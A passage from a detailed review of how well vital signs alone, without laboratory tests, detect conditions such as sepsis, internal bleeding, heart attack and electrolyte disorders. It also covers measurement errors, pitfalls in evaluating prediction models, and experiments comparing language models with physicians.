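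Lactate adds information even when vital signs are already abnormal. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Factors for Clinical Deterioration after Admission*, Henning, Oedorf and colleagues (2015) followed 532 emergency patients who had markedly abnormal vital signs or a high lactate but were not in shock. After admission, 53 of them died, developed kidney failure, or needed a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure. After adjustment for the other predictors, a lactate above 4 mmol/L was associated with 5.1 times the odds of one of these outcomes, compared with 3.1 times for a heart rate of 130 or more and 2.5 times for low bicarbonate, a sign of acid in the blood. A formula that combined lactate, heart rate, bicarbonate and age had an AUROC of only 0.70 in the next 254 patients, so much of the risk remained unexplained even with the blood results.

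Lactate is also an imperfect reference standard for shock. *Capillary refill time during fluid resuscitation in patients with sepsis-related hyperlactatemia* notes that lactate can rise for reasons other than a lack of oxygen, and that doctors who misread it may give too much fluid.

### Internal bleeding

When someone bleeds, the heart speeds up and the vessels narrow before blood pressure falls. Under the "rule of 30" from the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO), losing about 30% of the blood corresponds to a heart rate 30 beats per minute higher and a systolic pressure 30 mmHg lower. For a 70 kg adult who is not pregnant, 30% is about 1.5 litres. Blood volume increases during pregnancy, so a woman can lose more before her vital signs change, according to *Innovations in vital signs measurement for the detection of hypertension and shock*.

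Clinical signs often do not show how much blood an individual patient has lost. *A Systematic Review of the Relationship between Blood Loss and Clinical Signs* discusses a study by Hick and colleagues of women in the first three months of pregnancy, which found no association between clinical signs and the amount of blood in the abdomen. Hick and colleagues estimated that surgeons who relied on those signs might treat more than a third of patients inappropriately.

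*Spontaneous Heterotopic Pregnancy Associated with Massive Intraperitoneal Haemorrhage* gives the readings for one such patient over nearly seven hours. She had one pregnancy in the womb and another outside it, which had ruptured and bled heavily into her abdomen.

| Time | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Respiratory rate | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | 70 | 108/71 | 20 | Not recorded |
| 11:50 | 112 | 115/59 | 16 | 2 |
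| 12:30 | 69 | 93/57 | 25 | 6 |
| 13:20 | 69 | 101/79 | 16 | 1 |
| 14:50 | 62 | 117/72 | 20 | Not recorded |
| 17:45 | 86 | 108/62 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

At 14:50 her shock index was 62 ÷ 117, or 0.53, which is normal for a healthy adult at rest. A slow heart rate during heavy bleeding may come from a nerve reflex triggered by blood in the abdomen. The 12:30 readings were alarming, but a system given only the 13:20 or 14:50 readings would have had little reason to raise an alarm. Her pain score, however, was 10 out of 10 when the ambulance crew first recorded it.

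*Incidence of Ectopic Pregnancies at a Tertiary Care Center of Tribal India* reports 92 ectopic pregnancies, of which 78 had ruptured. Only 12 of the women were in shock, so at most 15% of those with ruptures were in shock. Many of the others had probably not bled enough to cause shock, since only 30% had more than 200 ml of blood in the abdomen. But they still needed surgery, and some might have gone on to bleed more.

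A pregnancy test followed by an ultrasound scan reveals a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Urine pregnancy tests were positive in all 92 women. The lack of blood tests matters less in this disease, because haemoglobin can stay near normal for hours. A bleeding patient loses red cells and fluid together, so the concentration falls only as fluid replaces the lost blood.

After an injury, lactate is more helpful. *Predictors of Mortality and Prehospital Monitoring Limitations in Blunt Trauma Patients* compares 40 survivors with 30 patients who died. Both groups had a median heart rate of 100 before reaching hospital, but lactate on admission was higher in those who died.

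### Heart attack and pulmonary embolism

In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The rest of the muscle can usually pump enough blood to keep blood pressure and oxygen saturation normal, sometimes throughout the illness. Vital signs change because of extensive damage, an unstable heart rhythm, or pain. Even a troponin test can be negative in the first few hours, so doctors often repeat it.

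All three of the Sheffield patients who needed urgent treatment to reopen a heart artery had a NEWS2 score of 4 or less. Three patients are too few to estimate sensitivity, and they were not typical. Ambulances in Sheffield take people with the most obvious kind of heart attack directly to a specialist unit, so Goodacre and colleagues' study did not include those people.

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. A small clot may not lower oxygen saturation, because blood still flows through the remaining arteries. A large clot makes it harder for the right side of the heart to pump blood through the lungs, so less blood reaches the left side and the rest of the body. A faster heartbeat and narrower blood vessels can keep blood pressure normal for hours or days, until the right side of the heart fails. A D-dimer test can help rule out a clot, and a CT scan of the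 lung arteries shows it directly.

*Prognostic Value of Arterial Lactate in Predicting In-Hospital Mortality* reports that, among patients with an embolism and normal blood pressure, those with higher lactate on arrival were more likely to die in hospital. It attributes this to poor blood flow masked by normal pressure. All of its patients had already been diagnosed, so it cannot show how many embolisms a system relying on vital signs would miss. In Sheffield, the one patient who needed clot-dissolving drugs for a massive embolism had a low NEWS2.

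### Diabetic ketoacidosis and salt disorders

People in diabetic ketoacidosis may offset the acid in their blood by breathing more deeply instead of much faster, and respiratory rate does not measure depth. High blood sugar also makes them lose water in their urine, which raises the heart rate, but blood pressure can stay normal for many hours. A bedside meter for glucose and ketones, or a blood gas test, reveals the condition.

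Eight of the Sheffield patients needed an insulin infusion for ketoacidosis or a related condition with extremely high blood sugar, and five of the eight had a NEWS2 score of 4 or less.

Potassium disorders can be even harder to detect. The body does not compensate in a way that a nurse could observe at the bedside, and heart rate may stay normal until the heart's electrical system begins to fail. The heart can then stop with little warning. NEWS2 missed four of the ten patients who needed intravenous treatment for high or low potassium.

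Low sodium draws water into the brain's cells and makes them swell. If sodium falls over days, the cells adapt by shedding salts, and the patient may have few symptoms. A rapid fall can cause confusion or seizures while all five vital signs remain normal. Two patients in Sheffield had symptoms of this kind that needed urgent treatment, and NEWS2 missed one of them. In both potassium and sodium disorders, a blood test gives the diagnosis.

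### Accuracy by disease

The table below summarizes these results. For the smaller groups, it gives the number of patients flagged, because a percentage would suggest more precision than the data allow. These patients all come from the Sheffield study, whose design does not allow a separate estimate of specificity for each disease.

| Condition | Source | Patients | Bedside finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
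|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any need for time-critical treatment | Goodacre and colleagues | 3,990 (164 in need) | NEWS2 above 4 | 51.8% | 93.6% |
| Sepsis, low- and middle-income countries | Tong and Deng | 22 studies | qSOFA of 2 or more | 51% | 83% |
| Sepsis, suspected infection | *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score* | 556 (300 septic) | NEWS of 5 or more | 86% | 55% |
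| Sepsis, same patients | Same study | 556 (300 septic) | qSOFA of 2 or more | 34% | 90% |
| Sepsis, all ambulance patients | Piedmont and colleagues | 4,503 (78 septic) | NEWS2 of 5 or more | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| Lactate above 4 mmol/L in sepsis | *Stratifying septic patients using lactate* | 1,948 (381 with high lactate) | Persistent low blood pressure | 57% | 65% |
| Ruptured ectopic pregnancy | *Incidence of Ectopic Pregnancies at a Tertiary Care Center of Tribal India* | 92 (78 ruptured) | Shock | 15% at most | Not reported |
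| Need for blood products | Goodacre and colleagues | 15 | NEWS2 above 4 | 8 of 15 | – |
| Heart attack needing urgent treatment | Same study | 3 | NEWS2 above 4 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Massive pulmonary embolism | Same study | 1 | NEWS2 above 4 | 0 of 1 | – |
| Ketoacidosis or extreme high blood sugar | Same study | 8 | NEWS2 above 4 | 3 of 8 | – |
| Potassium disorder | Same study | 10 | NEWS2 above 4 | 6 of 10 | – |
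| Low sodium with brain symptoms | Same study | 2 | NEWS2 above 4 | 1 of 2 | – |

The evidence is much stronger for sepsis than for the last five conditions, which together account for only 24 patients. For those five, the physiology is a better reason than the counts to expect vital signs to miss cases.

### What vital signs detect well

Vital signs detect serious illness best once the lungs or circulation have visibly begun to fail. In Sheffield, NEWS2 flagged 14 of the 18 patients who needed help with breathing, 9 of the 11 who needed an emergency procedure to keep the airway open, and 5 of the 7 who needed support for their circulation beyond intravenous fluids.

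The scores also predict near-term death well. Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, report an AUROC of 0.88 for NEWS in predicting death within 24 hours among emergency patients. In the emergency department data from *Distributions of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) across a healthcare system*, 0.03% of patients with a score of 0 died within 48 hours, compared with 7.2% of those with a score of 7 or more.

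A patient with a low risk of death may still need urgent treatment. If a woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy has a low score and survives because surgeons operated in time, her score counts as correct in a study of mortality.

Some decisions need only vital signs and a history. For a patient who probably has sepsis and whose blood pressure is low, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, and suggests giving them in the ambulance if a hospital doctor is more than an hour away. A lactate result would not change that decision. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guideline allows up to three hours for tests to find out whether an infection is likely, a step that a system without those tests cannot complete.

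### Repeated readings

Quinten, van Meurs and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated vital sign measurements in the emergency department predict patient deterioration*, tested whether several readings predict deterioration better than one. They measured the vital signs of 359 patients with a suspected infection every 30 minutes for up to three hours. Within 72 hours, 106 of the patients deteriorated, defined as organ failure, intensive care or death.

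A model using age, sex and existing illnesses had an AUROC of 0.679. Adding mean arterial pressure on arrival raised it to 0.746, and adding the gap between the patient's highest and lowest pressure raised it to 0.800. Changes in respiratory rate also helped a little. Repeated measurements of heart rate and temperature added almost nothing.

The result for blood pressure is promising, but it came from the best of 12 models, and the researchers tested that model on the same patients they had used to build it. Treatment had also started, so some of the swings in pressure may reflect who received fluids. Of the 106 patients, 76 already met the definition when they arrived, so the model was partly detecting organ failure that blood tests could have shown at the time, rather than forecasting it. Detection is still useful to a system without access to those tests.

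### Errors in the measurements

Any vital sign can be measured incorrectly, though we have assumed correct measurements so far. Several common errors make a patient look healthier than they are.

Pulse oximeters are the best-documented example of measurement error. Skin pigment can absorb some of their light and distort the reading. An arterial blood gas test is more accurate. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the two methods in US hospital patients. At one hospital, when the oximeter read 92 to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, and the study included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial sample.

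Errors of this size can change a patient's NEWS2 score. NEWS2 gives one point for a saturation of 95% and three for 87%, so a reading of 95% when the true value is 87% would lower the total by two points and could keep the patient below the cut-off.

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, warns that oximeter-based estimates of how well the lungs take up oxygen are less accurate in patients with darker skin, in shock, or with readings below 90% or above 97%. Shock and low readings occur in serious illness, when accuracy matters most. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test medical oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from at least 10 people in its earlier guidance. The proposal did not cover devices sold for general wellness, which include many wearables.

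Carbon monoxide causes a different error because an ordinary oximeter cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide from haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Someone with severe poisoning from a faulty boiler can therefore have an oxygen saturation reading in the high nineties. A blood test that measures carbon monoxide directly detects the poisoning, and asking whether other people in the house have headaches might also reveal it.

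Respiratory rate is prone to error because staff often count it by eye. If a nurse counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, a patient who breathes 22 times a minute will be recorded as 20 or 24, depending on when the count starts, and only 24 adds a qSOFA point. Staff may also write down a typical number without counting. Even in Quinten and colleagues' study, which used bedside monitors and trained research staff, a quarter of the patients had no usable respiratory rate on arrival.

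A temperature reading depends on where on the body it is taken. Rectal readings are closer to the temperature of the internal organs than armpit or forehead readings, which can miss a fever. Ear thermometers are convenient, but their readings depend on how the nurse positions them. A recorded temperature of 37.4°C is therefore less certain if the record doesn't include the site.

Some readings are accurate but still misleading. Beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, limit heart rate, so a bleeding patient who takes them may have a heart rate of 80 instead of 120. Older people often have little or no fever with a serious infection. A system can allow for these effects only if it receives the patient's age and medicines along with the five vital signs.

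Software can also add errors. The Sheffield record system gave the maximum three points to any measurement entered as zero. Goodacre and colleagues checked these entries by hand, because a blood pressure of zero could mean either that the cuff could not detect a pulse in a patient with severe shock or that the equipment had failed. An agent reading the same record would need a way to distinguish the two cases.

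### What clinicians know before the blood results

Doctors and nurses also start with vital signs and no blood results, but unlike a language model, they can see and touch the patient. SCCM advises doctors to identify unstable septic shock by physical examination, and its list of signs includes not only low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat but also mottled skin, an ashen appearance and an altered mental state. Someone at the bedside can also notice a rigid abdomen, a swollen leg, deep breathing or breath that smells of ketones.

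Touch adds information to the vital signs. To measure capillary refill time, for example, a clinician presses on a fingertip until it turns pale and counts the seconds until the colour returns, which takes longer when little blood reaches the skin. In *A lactate-targeted resuscitation strategy may be associated with higher mortality*, an analysis of 378 patients with septic shock, 30% of those with a normal refill time died within 28 days, compared with 46% of those with an abnormal one. The doctors took this measurement after two hours of intensive care, so it may be less informative when patients first arrive at the hospital.

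An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and takes a few minutes. It can show a blocked heart artery before troponin rises, and dangerous potassium levels often change the shape of the trace. It may also show strain on the right side of the heart from a large embolism. A normal ECG does not rule out any of these three conditions, but the test gives clinicians information about them that vital signs are particularly poor at providing.

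This extra information only helps if clinicians use it. German paramedics did not record a suspicion of sepsis in any of the 106,936 cases that Piedmont and colleagues examined, although many of the patients would have screened positive on a score. Some crews may have told the hospital about a suspicion in person, but Piedmont and colleagues think this was rare. They put the accuracy of NEWS2 within the range of published machine-learning models. Software that calculated NEWS2 automatically could have prompted crews to consider sepsis more often, if they had recorded the vital signs.

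A language model could receive some of what clinicians notice if someone at the bedside typed in "grey and sweating" or uploaded an ECG. It would then have at least the information available at triage, and its performance would depend partly on the person who examined the patient. A model that receives readings from a wearable device, with nobody in the room, has neither the examination nor the ECG.

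## Prediction models with and without laboratory data

NEWS2 and qSOFA use fixed cut-offs that a nurse can apply by hand. Researchers have also trained specialised computer models on hospital records to find less obvious patterns in vital signs. Each model estimates the risk of one outcome, usually sepsis or deterioration (events such as death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care). The records often include blood results too, so researchers can train one model with those results and another without them, then compare how well they predict the outcome.

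### InSight

InSight predicts sepsis without blood tests, using heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and the changes in these measurements over time. In *Multicentre validation of a sepsis prediction algorithm using only vital sign data*, Mao and colleagues (2018) tested it on records of 684,443 patient encounters, 90,353 of them at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

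The AUROC was 0.92 for detecting sepsis and 0.87 for detecting severe sepsis, which also involves organ dysfunction. Four hours before onset, it was 0.85 for severe sepsis and 0.96 for septic shock.

*Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* (Komorowski, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes COMPOSER, a model that uses 40 variables, including laboratory results, and has an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 in emergency departments. Its lead of 0.02 or 0.03 over the model without laboratory data can't be reliably attributed to blood tests, because the two models were tested on different patients and AUROCs vary much more than that between studies. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which sepsis models for intensive care alone had AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.99.

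### Outcomes defined by the inputs

An outcome definition is circular when a model's inputs include the measurements that determine the correct answer. Sepsis, severe sepsis and septic shock are the three stages of the older classification. InSight receives three of the four measurements that help define sepsis. The organ dysfunction in severe sepsis may show only in blood results, which could be why InSight was less accurate for severe sepsis than for sepsis, even though patients with severe sepsis are sicker. Septic shock involves persistently low blood pressure, which is also one of InSight's inputs.

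*Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) identifies the same problem in several other sepsis risk scores. Training fits a model to its labels, so if a rule produced the labels, the model learns the rule. According to *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021), 21 of the 22 sepsis studies in one review used such rules for labeling, and their records contained the measurements the rules use.

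Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, showed the effect with records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They trained a neural network to predict the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends on a single blood test, bilirubin. With bilirubin among its 43 inputs, the network was correct 97% of the time. When they withheld bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted a normal liver score in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy was still 76%, because about 76% of the scores were normal. A hospital that checked only accuracy could overlook that the model had almost stopped detecting liver failure.

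Defining the outcome by measurements that the models also use can distort the comparison in either direction. An outcome based on SOFA, which includes blood results, exaggerates how much models lose without those results, while an outcome based on vital signs hides the loss. Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, reviewed 24 studies of models that used no laboratory values. In one of them, the event to predict was a vital sign staying outside its limits for more than 80% of a three-minute period. Blood tests could hardly improve on vital signs for predicting that event. Death is a fairer outcome because its definition includes neither kind of measurement.

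### Patients whom the records miss

In *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, Desautels, Calvert and colleagues (2016) tested an earlier version of InSight on about 22,900 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. This version used vital signs, age and a measure of consciousness, and had an AUROC of 0.88 at the onset of sepsis. The researchers counted a patient as septic if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's SOFA score had risen by at least two points around that time.

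Many patients had not had every blood test that SOFA requires, and the researchers scored any part of SOFA with a missing result as normal. A patient with a failing liver but no bilirubin test could therefore count as free of sepsis, and a low risk prediction from InSight would count as correct. This seriously limits what the study can show about which patients a system without blood tests would miss, because those patients may never have had the tests that would identify them.

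Desautels and colleagues also excluded patients whose sepsis began in the first seven hours of their stay, so that they could use the same group to compare predictions made up to four hours ahead. In an emergency department, many patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive.

The way a hospital keeps records can change which patients count as septic. The Boston hospital used two record systems over the period, and the older one held less detail about cultures. Under the same rule, 3.5% of stays in the older system were classed as sepsis, compared with 11.3% in the newer one, so the researchers used only the newer records.

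The choice of definition also affects which encounters count as sepsis. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied five definitions to 286,759 hospital encounters and found prevalences from 4.4% to 11.3%. Of the 21,550 encounters that met the 2016 definition, only 7,763 also met the definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### Rare events and false alarms

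Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It can be low even when the AUROC is high, because the AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is. Muralitharan and colleagues report that 0.68% of the UCSF patients in InSight's evaluation had septic shock, or 68 in every 10,000. A model that can reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the same cut-off would be expected to have an AUROC of roughly 0.96. At that cut-off, it would flag 61 of the 68 patients with septic shock and 993 of the 9,932 without it, so only about one alarm in 17 would be correct.

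If 11.3% of patients had the condition, as in the Boston intensive care unit, more than half of the alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Desautels and colleagues reported that precision, averaged over all cut-offs, was about 60% for InSight at the onset of sepsis and 28% for qSOFA.

A more typical model would raise more false alarms. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* cites a meta-analysis in which models predicting sepsis three to four hours ahead had a pooled sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 72%. At the 1.3% prevalence of sepsis in the UCSF data, about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

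These calculations assume one prediction per patient. Researchers can look back to exactly four hours before a known onset, but ward staff do not know when onset will occur, so a model in use has to make a new prediction every hour or so. Each prediction can raise a false alarm.

### The same patients with and without blood tests

The most direct way to measure the loss from omitting blood results is to train the same kind of model on the same patients with and without them. Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) did this in *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, using MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They used language models to help organise the data, but not to make the predictions. The outcome was an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours, or death in hospital.

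They compared two sets of inputs from the first hour of each visit. The "field-like" set, meant to resemble the information available at a mass-casualty incident, contained vital signs, age, sex, ethnicity, the patient's complaint, and bedside observations such as pain, alertness and the nurse's triage level. The "hospital-rich" set added haemoglobin, sodium, potassium, creatinine and urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear.

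The best field-like model had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best hospital-rich model. Two of the four hospital-rich models had AUROCs of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Extra variables can easily hurt a model that has too few examples to learn from, even though they cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker. The study covered 222 visits by just 64 patients because it used a small demonstration version of the database.

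The two sets of models may not have been tested on the same visits. Every accuracy figure for the field-like models matches a whole number of correct answers out of 67 visits, but one figure for the hospital-rich models, 0.65, does not.

Sebastian and colleagues also added the inputs in stages, which gives a clearer comparison. The table shows the AUROC at each stage for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and for three methods that combine many decision trees.

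| Model | Vital signs | Vital signs and observations | Vital signs, observations and blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LightGBM | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Adding blood tests raised the AUROC by 0 to 0.06. A test set of 67 visits would include only about 18 with the outcome, so the margin of error on any one of these figures is roughly ±0.13, and wider if some patients appear more than once. The results are compatible with blood tests providing no benefit or a substantial one.

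The design also limited what the blood tests could contribute. They did not include lactate or troponin, and many results take more than an hour to arrive. The researchers replaced missing values with the average. None of the patients died in hospital, so the only outcome was admission to intensive care, which doctors decide partly from vital signs. Sebastian and colleagues plan to repeat the work on the full database, which would give a much more reliable answer.

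Other researchers have compared models that use vital signs with older scores that include blood results. In the Boston intensive care data, InSight had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for SOFA and 0.70 for SAPS II, another severity score. But Desautels and colleagues calculated SOFA and SAPS II once, on admission, and InSight at the onset of sepsis, so InSight used more recent data.

*Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction*, which used records from 461 US hospitals, reports that a model with age and six routine measurements also beat SOFA, even when SOFA was calculated at onset. However, SOFA was not designed to forecast sepsis. These comparisons show that a trained model using vital signs can outperform a simple score that uses blood results, but they do not show how much adding blood results would improve the trained model.

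### Models built on blood tests

Blood tests can predict death well without vital signs. *Development and validation of prognostic machine learning models* (Jawad, Shaker and colleagues, 2024) used routine blood tests, age and sex from 48,841 emergency admissions in Copenhagen. The best models had an AUROC of 0.93 for death within three days. With only five variables, the best model still had an AUROC of 0.89.

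For comparison, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours in the emergency patients Pospíšil and colleagues studied. This suggests that vital signs and laboratory tests provide much of the same information, though it does not show which is better, because the patients and time periods differ. Patients close to death often have abnormal results on both, so a model that has one may gain little from the other.

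The Copenhagen models had the same trouble with rare events as InSight. Only 0.7% of all the patients died within three days, and just 4% of the patients flagged by one of the best models did.

Blood results can also cause a model to give false positives. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025), Chaganti, Singh and colleagues built a sepsis model that used blood tests, vital signs, age and sex and had an AUROC of 0.90. Its specificity was 80% overall but 47 to 70% in groups of patients with conditions such as chronic kidney disease, liver disease and clotting disorders. A high creatinine level may mean that sepsis is damaging the kidneys, or that they have worked poorly for years. An earlier result or the patient's history would help distinguish the two.

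Even the overall figure may be too high. The researchers left out of training more than 11,000 patients who had a positive culture or a billing code for sepsis but did not meet the definition of sepsis. In practice, a model has to handle such unclear cases.

### Estimating blood results from vital signs

If software could work out blood results from vital signs, the lack of a laboratory would matter less. Studies of consumer wearables provide some evidence that it can. Models given continuous heart rate, temperature, movement and skin conductance can predict several blood results with lower error than models given vital signs from clinic visits. They do better when the person has worn the device for longer and when the monitoring is close in time to the blood test.

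A prediction can have lower error than one based on a clinic reading and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The relationship between vital signs and laboratory values can also shift when a patient falls ill. Personal models were used to estimate haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) from clinic vital signs in two patients with several years of hospital records. The models' accuracy changed over time, particularly around a heart attack or a life-threatening emergency visit. A model that works well in ordinary life may therefore be least reliable in an emergency.

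In intensive care, some blood results are hard to predict even from other blood tests. Hagmann and colleagues tried to explain the liver score using two liver enzymes, a clotting test and the platelet count. These accounted for 26% of the variation, compared with 100% for bilirubin. They also trained a new neural network on the 42 measurements other than bilirubin. It was correct 76% of the time, about the same as predicting a normal score for everyone, and a model using only five vital signs is unlikely to do better.

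Like a shock index, a haemoglobin level estimated from heart rate and blood pressure adds no information to those readings. Treating the estimate as a measured blood result would count the same evidence twice.

### What a test order reveals

Informative missingness means that the presence or absence of a measurement itself helps to predict the outcome. For example, a lactate test ordered at three in the morning suggests that someone was worried about the patient, whatever the result.

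Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival, even without knowing the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders, including the time of day, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered the test, predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

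A model trained with laboratory data can learn from both the test results and the suspicion that led a doctor to order them. Removing the laboratory data removes both, so the drop in accuracy overstates what the results alone contributed. A language model working only from vital signs also lacks both. If it monitors someone at home, there may have been no doctor to suspect illness.

Researchers can limit this effect when they design a model. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model by Prasad and colleagues that uses only data available at triage, so that it does not learn from tests that staff ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Chaganti and colleagues used blood tests but excluded those that were missing much more often in one group than in the other.

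Requiring complete records creates a different bias. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients classed as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A study that includes only patients with many blood results will therefore contain too many ill people, and too few who look well and whose illness is hardest to detect from vital signs.

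Many sepsis labels also depend on doctors' suspicion, because the labeling rules count cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection. In the Mannheim data, whether doctors suspected an infection accounted for 98% of the variation in the 2016 sepsis label. Without that information, the SOFA score, white cell count, sodium, cardiac output and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) together accounted for only 6%, partly because nearly all of these intensive care patients already had organ dysfunction. Even so, a model that predicts sepsis in such records largely predicts when doctors will suspect an infection.

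### Predicting deterioration and naming the cause

Models that predict deterioration may lose little accuracy without blood tests, because they can detect that a patient is getting worse without identifying the disease. The evidence for a small loss is weak, since the best direct comparison had only 64 patients.

A model can also fail completely to detect one disease with only a small loss in overall AUROC. The overall AUROC for deterioration is an average over all the patients who deteriorate. Suppose one in 50 of them has a potassium disorder, and a model has an AUROC of 0.50 for these patients, no better than chance, and 0.90 for the others. Its overall AUROC is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.892. A blood test that raised the AUROC for the patients with potassium disorders to 0.90 would improve the overall AUROC by 0.008, but it could prevent a cardiac arrest in those patients.

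Identifying the cause of a patient's condition from vital signs is harder than estimating risk, because a bleeding patient and a septic patient may have the same heart rate, blood pressure and estimated risk of death, even though one needs surgery and the other needs antibiotics. Most of the 24 studies that Muralitharan and colleagues reviewed predicted general events such as death, cardiac arrest or unstable vital signs, so they provide little evidence on whether a model could tell these patients apart.

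Sepsis models come closer to identifying a cause, but they depend on evidence of infection. Of the patients whom Chaganti and colleagues' model flagged, 36% had sepsis, rising to 77% among flagged patients whose billing codes confirmed an infection. The increase is partly because sepsis is more common in people with infections, but someone still has to find out that a patient has one. A cough or painful urination can suggest an infection before any blood test.

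### What applies to language models

The physiological limits on these specialised models also apply to language models. If a specialised model predicts an outcome well, and the outcome is not defined by the model's own inputs, those inputs must contain enough information to predict it. A language model may still miss that information. InSight learned from thousands of patients with known outcomes, whereas a general language model may never have trained on such records and may weigh the same numbers poorly.

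Models trained on local records can also perform worse at other hospitals. Al-Juhani and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 at the hospital that developed it to 0.76 elsewhere. A language model that relies on general medical knowledge might depend less on one hospital's practices, but researchers would have to test it at several hospitals to find out.

Unlike InSight, language models can read a complaint in the patient's own words, ask about medicines, or recommend a pregnancy test. But a specialised model gives a numerical risk, so a hospital can choose a cut-off and measure how many patients that cut-off misses. If a language model gives only a triage level, staff have no such cut-off to adjust.

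The problems with hospital records affect any system tested on them. If a language model receives vital signs and the label comes from a rule based on the same vital signs, its accuracy will look too high. If the records treat missing blood results as normal, the model's reassurance will count as correct even for patients whose illness nobody tested for.

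## Experiments that give language models more or less data

Some researchers have varied how much information a language model gets about the same patients and compared its answers. Nearly all of these experiments include the patient's complaint or history, so they show what a model can do with triage information and what tests add, but not how it would perform with only the five vital signs.

### Emergency patients at three stages

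*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians read the same text from each patient's record at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians judged whether each list included the final diagnosis or one very close to it. They did not know which lists came from the model and could rarely guess.

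*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes what the record contained at each stage.

| Stage | New information | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, means of arrival, and the triage nurse's note, urgency level and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
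| Emergency physician | History, examination, blood results, scan reports and the physician's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | The admitting doctors' history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients, nine more than the better physician. Its lead fell to eight patients at the next stage and two at admission.

At the second stage, when blood and scan results became available, o1 correctly diagnosed four more patients than at the first, a difference that could easily be chance. Even that gain may not come from the tests, because the record now also contained a doctor's history, examination and reasoning. At admission, when the model could read what the admitting doctors thought was wrong, it correctly diagnosed another seven.

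The triage stage was also easier than working from vital signs would be, because a nurse had already written down a presumptive diagnosis. Doctors had admitted every patient to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the study can't show how often o1 would confuse a seriously ill patient with one well enough to go home. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, rather than the exact diagnosis.

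In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, received only the information available at triage. It listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but 62% or fewer in about a quarter of the cases. It did not do significantly better than physicians or the older GPT-4.

### Weighing a test result

Blackwell's theorem assumes that whoever receives a test result weighs it correctly. Brodeur and colleagues tested this by giving o1-preview short primary care cases and asking for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table compares its median answers, from the earlier version of the study, with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges from an expert panel.

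| Case | Stage | Reference range | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 80% |
| Pneumonia | Positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia | Negative result | 10–19% | 29% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | Before the test | 1–4.4% | 5% | 10% |
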